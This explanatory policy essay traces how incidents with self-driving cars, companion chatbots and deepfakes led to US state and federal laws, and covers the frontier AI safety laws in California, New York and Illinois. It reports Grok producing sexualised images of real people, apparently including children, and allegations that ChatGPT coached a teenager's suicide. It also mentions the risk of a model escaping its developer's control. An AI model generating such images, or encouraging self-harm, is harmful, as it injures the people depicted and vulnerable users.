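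Herzberg's death ended Uber's programme in Arizona but did little to tighten the state's general rules. Arizona had attracted Uber partly by imposing few requirements. Governor Doug Ducey welcomed its cars in 2016 after California revoked their registrations, and less than three weeks before the crash he signed an order allowing cars with nobody inside. Eight days after Herzberg's death, he suspended Uber's testing. Uber closed its Arizona operation that May, METRO Magazine reported. The suspension applied only to Uber, and Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, started charging for rides near Phoenix before the end of the year. In 2021 Arizona's legislators wrote much of Ducey's permissive approach into statute.

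### Did the crash stop the Senate bill?

Congress was considering two bills at the time. The House had passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017, and a Senate committee had approved the AV START Act a month later. Both would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of self-driving cars, but left licensing and traffic law to them. NHTSA had not written any standards for driving software, so the bills would in effect have been a moratorium on state rules in that area until it did.

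AV START, which the Senate never voted on, had stalled before the crash. It had already waited over five months for a floor vote, and Senator Dianne Feinstein was among the Democrats blocking the fast procedure, which needs every senator's consent. On 14 March, four days before the crash, five Democratic senators sent the bill's sponsors a letter of objections, including that the bill would preempt state safety rules indefinitely, even if federal standards were never issued.

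Herzberg's death gave these senators a vivid example and probably made others less willing to hurry. The sponsors offered concessions and tried to attach the bill to year-end spending legislation in December 2018, but that failed too. Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell introduced similar bills in 2020 and 2021, and neither became law, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The dispute over state power better explains why the bills failed, because it began before the crash and outlasted it. I would guess that the crash at most removed a small remaining chance of a law in 2018.

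### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

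Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, they showed video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection, but had never described the dragging aloud. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both safety and misrepresentation. The DMV learned of the dragging and the omission together, so the timing can't show which reason mattered more. The omission made things worse for Cruise, which paid NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine over a false one. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

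San Francisco had no power to suspend the companies' permits, so it could only protest and go to court. That August, the state Public Utilities Commission had let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at all hours, although the fire department had recorded more than 50 cases of driverless cars getting in its way.

After the crash, state senator Dave Cortese introduced SB 915, which would have let cities issue their own permits and limit the number of robotaxis. It passed the state Senate, but Cortese withdrew it in July 2024 when it faced heavy changes in an Assembly committee. Another bill, AB 1777, became law that year. Since July 2026, it has let police report a driverless car's traffic violations to the DMV and required companies to move their cars out of an emergency area when officials ask. It gives cities no say over which companies operate.

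### A freeway ban and the push for local control

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV also cited a car that tried to pass police officers while they were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Before its cars can return to the freeways, Waymo must show that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

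| Event | Harm | State response | Days until response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, March 2018 | One death | Governor suspended Uber's testing | 8 |
| San Francisco, October 2023 | One serious injury | DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits | 22 |
| Highway 101, November 2026 | None | DMV barred Waymo from freeways | 6 |

Officials responded fastest to the least harmful of the three events. Waymo's record helps explain this. The company had already halted freeway rides once in 2026 over safety problems, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In all three cases, officials used existing powers against a single company, so they did not have to wait for a legislature.

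Waymo also stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This looks like a California effect without any new standard. If the same software drives the cars everywhere, a fault that one state finds is a reason to stop in the others.

Cities have mostly had to ask for the power to regulate self-driving cars. In September 2026, San Diego's council passed a resolution calling for local control (The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, 2026, *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles*). *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) mentions recent cases of driverless taxis getting in the way of first responders. Local transport officials repeated the call for local control in November, after the freeway ban and an incident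 at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

San Francisco sought federal rules instead. Waymo cars had stopped and blocked traffic during a power cut, and there were more jams on 4 July 2026. That month Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had promoted Waymo's growth, backed Representative Kevin Mullin's bill to control driverless cars, especially around first responders, according to DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*. Companies usually appeal to Congress to escape state rules, but a city also has reason to appeal when its state has given it no authority to regulate.

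The Minneapolis council passed an ordinance that would have required a person in every self-driving vehicle, which defeats the purpose of a robotaxi. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and the council failed to override the veto in October 2026, FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reported. Supporters planned another attempt, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

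Some states are adding their own requirements. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially. An Illinois bill would create pilot projects and have the state design a driving test for the software, according to a newsletter from the trade group ASA.

### Crash reports and the new federal bills

NHTSA has responded to self-driving accidents mainly by collecting information. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and gave them one day to report the most serious. In June 2025 it relaxed the order, allowing five days for serious crashes and no longer requiring reports of many minor crashes that caused under $1,000 of damage. States can still require their own reports, and California has long done so. For oil tankers, by contrast, federal reporting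 requirements preempted Washington State's.

Latta's latest bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would give companies until 30 days after a serious crash, or 10 days after learning of it, whichever is later, to report it. If that replaced the current order, NHTSA could learn of a death weeks later than it does now. Companies would also have to report only crashes, so a car that blocked an ambulance without touching it would not count. Representative Lori Trahan had asked for more data on such stoppages at a hearing in January 2026.

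The bill would require a "safety case", a manufacturer's written argument, with evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case must cover, among other things, how the system responds to emergency vehicles and school buses. In return, states and cities would lose some of their power over the vehicle, though how much is unclear because two summaries of the draft differ. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* describes the draft as stopping them from restricting vehicles that have a compliant safety case. A summary by PolicyRisk describes a narrower limit, under which states could not ban the manufacture or sale of such vehicles but would keep their rules on traffic, registration, inspection, insurance and liability. California's freeway restriction probably would not survive under Sidley's reading but might under PolicyRisk's.

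A company would have to hand over its safety case only if NHTSA asked for it. States could therefore lose power because of a document that no regulator had read. This is a serious weakness in the bill, because the central issue in the Cruise case was what the company chose to show regulators.

A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Dingell, who had helped write it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. According to Smart Cities Dive, opponents objected to preemption and weak data reporting. An industry group that represents Waymo supported the bill and unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). In May, the full committee voted 48–1 to approve a separate vehicle safety bill that had no major provisions on self-driving cars.

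Legislation on driverless trucks has advanced more easily in Congress. Another House committee voted 62–2 that month for a highway bill that includes a federal framework for them (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The framework would confirm that existing federal preemption on truck safety covers automated trucks, and Rep. Fong's office says it would override state laws that require a human driver. The case for uniform rules is stronger for trucks, because a truck may cross five states in one trip while a robotaxi usually stays in one metropolitan area. But the vote is weak evidence that members supported the framework, since the same bill contained $580 billion for roads, bridges and transit.

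NHTSA could also displace some state rules without a new statute. After incidents involving construction zones, school buses and first responders, it plans to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars and tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It aims to finish before President Trump's term ends. If these become formal safety standards, the 1966 statute would preempt any state performance standard that differs from them. Courts would probably have to decide whether a permit condition, such as staying off freeways, counts as a performance standard.

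### Did the rules follow risk or publicity?

The NTSB told the Senate that 36,560 people died on US roads in 2018, which is about one death for every 89 million miles driven. Uber's test cars had covered perhaps two or three million miles before one killed Herzberg. At the average human rate, the chance of at least one death over that distance is 2 to 3%. That is grounds for suspicion, but one death is too few to estimate the true rate reliably. The disabled brakes and the unsupervised operator were better reasons to suspend Uber than the statistics.

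Cruise's cars had driven over five million miles without a human driver. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that the fault behind the dragging might cause a serious injury once in every 10 to 100 million miles. For a fault that rare, a recall and a software update might have been enough, without a suspension. But regulators get the data behind such estimates from companies, and the DMV had just found that it couldn't rely on Cruise to provide it.

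Waymo has the best evidence of safety. Its researchers compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. If that is roughly right, keeping its cars off city streets would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. But the comparison covered only ordinary streets, so it doesn't show whether the freeway ban was justified. Crash rates also leave out incidents such as a car blocking a fire engine or driving through roadworks without hitting anyone. The DMV had a reasonable case for acting on repeated near misses rather than waiting until a worker was killed.

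City politicians seem to respond more to publicity. When a Waymo car killed KitKat, a well-known neighbourhood cat in San Francisco, in October 2025, a city supervisor called for local voters to decide whether driverless cars could operate. By 2024, NHTSA had linked at least 13 fatal crashes to drivers' misuse of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but needs a person to supervise it, but no state responded with a permit system like the one for robotaxis. Teslas have driven billions of miles on Autopilot, so its rate of fatal crashes may be low. But state permit rules generally depend on whether the software or a person counts as the driver, not on the number of deaths, so they don't cover a system that leaves a person in charge.

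## Which harms from chatbots and faked media led to state laws?

California could suspend Cruise within weeks because driverless cars need a permit there. No state requires such a permit for chatbots or image generators, so when one is involved in harm, officials have to sue under general laws or ask the legislature for a new law. Since 2024 they have often done both. The best-known cases are the suicides of two teenagers who had confided in chatbots, a fake phone call from President Joe Biden, and faked sexual images of real people.

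If chatbots contributed to the suicides, those deaths were accidents. Faked media is nearly always misuse, so the laws against it are weaker evidence about whether AI accidents lead to state laws.

### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning and carrying out his suicide.

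No court has decided whether a chatbot caused either death. Garcia's case settled in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. A San Francisco judge has since grouped his parents' case with 12 others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). OpenAI's legal responsibility was still in dispute when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* appeared in December 2026.

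Chat logs don't show what a user would have done without the chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that large will die by suicide whatever ChatGPT writes, and ChatGPT may also have prevented some suicides. The lawsuits can establish whether a company was careless in a particular case, but not whether chatbots make suicide more common.

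Legislators sometimes presented allegations as fact. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis for members about to vote, stated without qualification that ChatGPT had "coached" a teenager to take his own life. Such statements can contribute to an availability cascade, in which repetition turns a claim into common knowledge.

### How California's SB 243 changed

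Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, on 30 January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. The bill's link to Setzer's death is unusually clear. In April, Padilla told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the death had made the danger to children "evident", according to the committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). Garcia held a press conference with him and testified at several hearings.

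Raine's death did not prompt the bill, which the state Senate passed on 3 June, before the Raine lawsuit. After the lawsuit, Senator Steve Padilla wrote to every legislator to stress the need for safeguards, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. But the amendments of 4 September, nine days after the lawsuit, left the bill weaker in most respects than it had been in July.

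| Subject | Version of 3 July 2025 | Version of 4 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | All users, at the start and every three hours | At the start if a reasonable person could be misled. Every three hours only for users known to be minors |
| Features that encourage heavier use | Operators must take reasonable steps to prevent them | No rule |
| Independent audits | Required regularly | Not required |
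| Yearly report to the state | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the operator referred users to crisis services, and what its protocols are |
| Sexual content for minors | No rule | Reasonable measures against explicit images and against telling minors to engage in sexual conduct |

Trade groups had objected to the audits and repeated notices, according to the California Legislature's July analysis. They also opposed a provision they called "overly punitive", but it remained. It lets injured users sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support because of the amendments.

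The Senate had passed the earlier bill by 28 votes to 5. It passed the final one by 33 to 3, the Assembly passed it by 59 to 1, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. Raine's death may explain some of the extra votes, but so may the concessions to industry.

SB 243 probably would not have helped Raine. It mainly requires a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. If OpenAI's account is right, ChatGPT had already referred him to such services repeatedly. The law also requires measures to keep the chatbot from producing suicidal content, which could have helped more if his parents' account is right.

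### Twelve state laws on companion chatbots

Despite the title of Padilla's press release, New York had enacted a companion chatbot law a few months earlier, as part of its budget. The New York law requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. It adds no extra protections for minors, and the attorney general enforces it. New York's definition refers to a chatbot's ability to remember users or send them unprompted messages, and California's is slightly broader because it does not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

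The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026. Legislators in many states heard from parents whose children had died, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026). By September, twelve states had chatbot laws, including Republican states such as Idaho and Nebraska. Florida, where Setzer lived, was not among them, and legislators elsewhere evidently did not need a famous case in their own state to act.

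Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve laws require disclosure that the user is talking to an AI and a protocol for suicidal users. Beyond that they differ:

| Subject | Most common approach | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots the law covers | Humanlike ones that keep up a relationship over time | Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any that simulate human conversation, with some exemptions |
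| Minors | Reasonable measures against sexual content and emotional manipulation | New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's add no duties. Connecticut bans offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of listed harms |
| Learning a user's age | Duties apply if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor | Colorado and Georgia require reasonable efforts to estimate age |
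| Suicidal users | Refer them to crisis services | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require further steps for repeated or severe signs |

Lawyers disagree about how much trouble these differences cause. In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) call the state laws "broadly similar", while IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described a "rapidly emerging patchwork". Both descriptions fit, because a company could meet most of the duties by following the strictest version everywhere. Working out which products are covered is probably the expensive part, since the same product might count as a companion chatbot in Iowa but only as a chatbot in Oregon. Connecticut's ban could push a company to stop serving minors there, but that would be because the ban is strict, not because state laws differ.

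California and New York, the first two states to act, have since passed stricter laws. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law that makes chatbot developers assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits, which legislators had cut from SB 243 a year earlier. In October Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18, such as claiming to have emotions, flattering the child or encouraging secrecy (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Companies must also check users' ages by more than one method, and at least one must not rely on government identification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

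States have also used existing laws. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The attorneys general allege violations of consumer protection law, including harm to children. Five of the eight states had no companion chatbot law, including Arizona, whose governor had vetoed a chatbot bill that year.

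### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate.

Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under a 1991 statute on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. Like the FDA after the Tylenol poisonings, the FCC acted quickly because it already had the authority. It had also opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls two months before the call. Unlike the FDA's rule, the FCC's ruling helped the states, because state attorneys general can also enforce the 1991 statute. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million.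 In 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

Texas and California passed laws on election deepfakes in 2019. Five states had such laws by the time of the call, and about 20 did by the November election. The call gave legislators a good example, but they had other reasons to act, since it was a presidential election year and voice cloning had just become cheap. New Hampshire's legislature already had a bill on AI in political advertising before the call, and passed it that year.

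Some of these laws have failed in court. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two, weeks after Elon Musk shared a video that imitated Vice President Kamala Harris's voice. Christopher Kohls, who had made the video as a parody, sued. A federal judge struck down one law, which restricted deceptive election content, for violating the First Amendment. The other law required large platforms to remove or label such content. The judge ruled that it was preempted by Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects websites from liability for what users post.

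### Faked sexual images and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover fakes in 2019, before the best-known cases. In October 2023, students at high schools in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas, used AI to make fake nude pictures of classmates. Two of the victims, Francesca Mani and Elliston Berry, both 14, campaigned with their mothers for new laws. In January 2024, faked sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X, where one drew tens of millions of views before X removed it.

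New Jersey made such fakes a crime in April 2025, a year and a half after the Westfield case. In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who cited Berry's case, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in June 2024. The Senate passed it without objection and the House by 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-made. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

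By 2025 most states had laws on faked sexual images, but the laws differed. Virginia's applies only if the person sharing the image means to coerce, harass or intimidate someone, while the federal crime can also cover unintended harm. Large technology companies supported the federal bill. Differing state laws and industry support are supposed to lead to preemption, yet Congress added a federal crime and included no clause to displace the state ones. A criminal law against individuals costs companies little, so they didn't have much reason to ask for a federal limit on state laws.

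San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudify" websites in August 2024 under existing state and federal laws.

### The Grok images

Starting in late December 2025, X users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

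California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January 2026 and ordered xAI to stop two days later. By 23 January, 35 attorneys general had signed a joint letter to the company. X first limited the image tool to paying users, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Bonta could act quickly partly because an amendment to California's law on sexual deepfakes had taken effect on 1 January. The amendment extended liability to people who knowingly help others make such deepfakes.

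Most earlier laws were aimed at people who make or share images, but in this case the company's own product made the image and published it. Many of the pictures also showed people in bikinis or underwear, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't count as intimate images unless certain body parts are visible. The Senate responded on 13 January by passing the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. Senators had first introduced it two years earlier, days after the Swift images appeared.

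### Why did these bills pass so easily?

All seven sponsors listed with the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) were Democrats, but only four members of the two chambers voted against the final version. One common explanation for such broad support is that people respond more strongly to an identified victim than to statistics. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found in a 2007 experiment that people gave about twice as much money to help a named, pictured girl as to help millions of hungry people described in statistics. A larger replication in 2023 found no such difference, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than it once seemed.

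Politics probably explains more. A bereaved parent can testify, meet legislators and return the next year, and few politicians want to vote against her on the record. Restricting what adults may read or say to a chatbot raises much stronger objections about freedom than restricting what a 12-year-old may. The bills also suited both parties, since many Republicans were already concerned about sexual content and many Democrats about the power of technology companies.

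Harm to children is not enough by itself to produce new laws, as school shootings show, but chatbots lack the organised public support that guns have. Trade associations mostly tried to narrow California's SB 243, and hardly anyone campaigns for a right to make fake nudes of classmates. Child safety was popular enough to become a main argument against the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

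How easily these bills passed is a poor sign of how much the laws will do. A legislator can support a bill's stated purpose while negotiating over what it requires, and most of the negotiation over SB 243 weakened it.

### Are the laws symbolic or too broad?

The Tech Oversight Project called the amended SB 243 "little more than value signaling". A company can comply by showing a notice and a hotline number, and many of the duties to minors apply only if the company knows the user's age, which gives it a reason not to ask. Supporters can answer that strengthening a weak law is easier than passing a new one, and California added audits within a year. The risk of private lawsuits also gives companies some reason to comply. In Washington State, courts can triple an injured user's damages, with the increase capped at $25,000, according to Mondaq. Most of the state laws don't take effect until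 2027, so there is almost no evidence yet of how well they work.

Other critics say the laws cover too much. Trade groups asked whether a chatbot that runs practice job interviews "meets a user's social needs", one of the tests in California's definition. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, whom Levy quotes, asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" under New York's law. A companion chatbot that tells a 12-year-old her poem is wonderful might be breaking that law's ban on flattery. Defenders usually reply that regulators and courts can settle such cases, as they do with the word "deceptive" in consumer law. Until they do, companies may withdraw harmless features.

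Broad wording is also a constitutional risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told California's legislators that SB 243 regulated speech by its content, so the state would have to show that it had a compelling goal and that the bill was written narrowly to meet it. The group accepted that preventing suicide was probably a compelling goal but thought the requirement to have a "protocol" was too vague. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that courts had already enjoined two other state laws meant to protect users, mainly children, from addictive or harmful online services.

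Judges have been more receptive to laws on intimate images, and the supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana have upheld bans on sharing real ones without consent. A ban on fake ones restricts little speech that anyone would defend. The takedown duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act is more open to legal challenge, because a platform with 48 hours to decide may delete lawful pictures to be safe. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to make sharing intimate images without consent a federal crime, objected to that part.

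Legal protection for what companion chatbots say falls somewhere between that for political parody and that for faked nudes. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case refused to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The case settled before an appeals court could consider the question, so states that regulate what chatbots tell children don't know how much of their laws would survive a court challenge.

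## How much of state and local AI law came from accidents?

The laws on companion chatbots followed the deaths of particular teenagers, and bereaved parents testified in support of the laws. Most state AI laws were not prompted by such an event. They cover subjects from health insurance to government purchasing, and the few that deal with frontier developers were based on forecasts of harm.

### How many AI laws have the states passed?

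MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts fewer than 200 state AI bills in 2023. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cites National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) figures of over 1,000 in 2025 and over 800 more by 20 March 2026. The 2026 count was above 1,500 by the time most legislatures had finished for the year, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups.

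Most of these bills fail. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, reports that 136 of 1,136 AI bills became law in 2025, or 12%. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts 159 AI laws for the same year. Its director, Brennen (2026), counts 109 for the first half of 2026 in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, slightly fewer than the 121 in the first half of 2025. The totals differ because trackers define an AI law differently. Brennen, for example, counts 28 laws on data centres separately.

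Many of the laws that pass impose no requirements on AI companies. The Institute for Family Studies found only 26 laws in 2025 that directly regulated them. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* counted 223 bills that year on the public sector's own use of AI, the most common theme. Such a bill might require state agencies to list the AI systems they use, which places no obligation on developers.

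Politicians still quote the larger number. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state bills when he complained that fifty states were going in fifty directions. A count of bills shows how interested legislators are in AI, but not what the law requires companies to do.

Failed bills still matter to companies that plan ahead for new laws. Bills aimed at the private sector rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to NCSL figures in IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026).

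Very few of the laws apply specifically to frontier developers. By early July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed general safety laws for them. Connecticut had adopted only one part of such laws, protection for whistleblowers at these companies. Frontier developers must also obey other AI laws when they sell a product those laws cover, such as a companion chatbot.

### Three frontier laws that nearly match

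California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their definitions. They apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. All three are about catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

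A large developer has to publish a framework explaining how it tests for these risks, what it does about them, and how it protects its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. None of the laws sets a required level of safety. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't publish a framework, doesn't follow the one it published, misleads people about catastrophic risk, or fails to report a critical safety incident.

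| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
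| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general, while the state emergency agency administers the law |
| Local rules on the subject | Barred | Not mentioned | Barred |

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws amount to a de facto national standard. That seems right, because a developer that reported every incident within 72 hours and paid for the Illinois audit would meet nearly all the important duties in all three states, with some extra filings and fees. The developer must also publish the auditor's report, with redactions, so people in other states, such as Texas, can read it too.

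The laws could still diverge. New York's Department of Financial Services may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

All three states also let a developer meet at least some of its duties by following a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if its audit requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A federal standard that all three accept could therefore remove much of the duplicated paperwork without preempting any state law.

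### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The frontier laws go back to SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model and to keep the ability to shut the model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee them. Wiener explicitly argued for acting before harm occurred, saying, "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

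Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September but agreed with Wiener on this point. "[W]e cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe," he wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He objected that the bill regulated models by size and ignored how risky their use was, although smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice.

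In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that evidence for policy can include simulations, tests and historical comparisons as well as harm that has already happened. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. That comparison is generous, because physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions, whereas AI experts disagree about when societal-scale harm might occur. As Bommasani, Singer and colleagues acknowledge, some think it is decades away and others think it could come within months.

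Much of the newer evidence in the report came from developers' disclosures of dangerous capabilities, not from accidents. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that they were necessary. One OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test.

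The timing suggests that the report shaped SB 53. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, but at first it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents in early July, three weeks after the experts' report came out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, that the bill sought to carry out the report's recommendations. The committee illustrated the danger with experiments. In one, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In another, researchers modified a drug-design system, which produced 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours.

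Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law still covers models by size, with the same 10²⁶ threshold as SB 1047, so his main written objection to the earlier bill still applied. It did change the burden on developers, who now mostly have to disclose what they do. The legislature also dropped a July proposal for yearly audits starting in 2030.

Perhaps a law has to be mild to pass when no accident supports it. But the experts also had their own reason to favour disclosure. They worried about what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave no time to act. Requiring companies to publish their tests and report incidents costs relatively little and produces some of the missing evidence. On this view, disclosure is a sensible first step regardless of the politics.

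### How New York and Illinois followed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. The sponsors had wanted outside audits but gave them up. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the condition that the legislature amend it. In her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed the amendments, which brought most of the act into line with California's law.

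Illinois then borrowed from both. The official introduction date of its bill, SB 315, can mislead because the president of the state Senate filed it in January 2025 as a placeholder titled "BUSINESS-TECH", according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first amendment on 11 May 2026, and the Senate passed the bill ten days later by 52 votes to 5. The House passed it on 27 May by 110 to 0. A similar bill with the same name, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, dates from February 2026.

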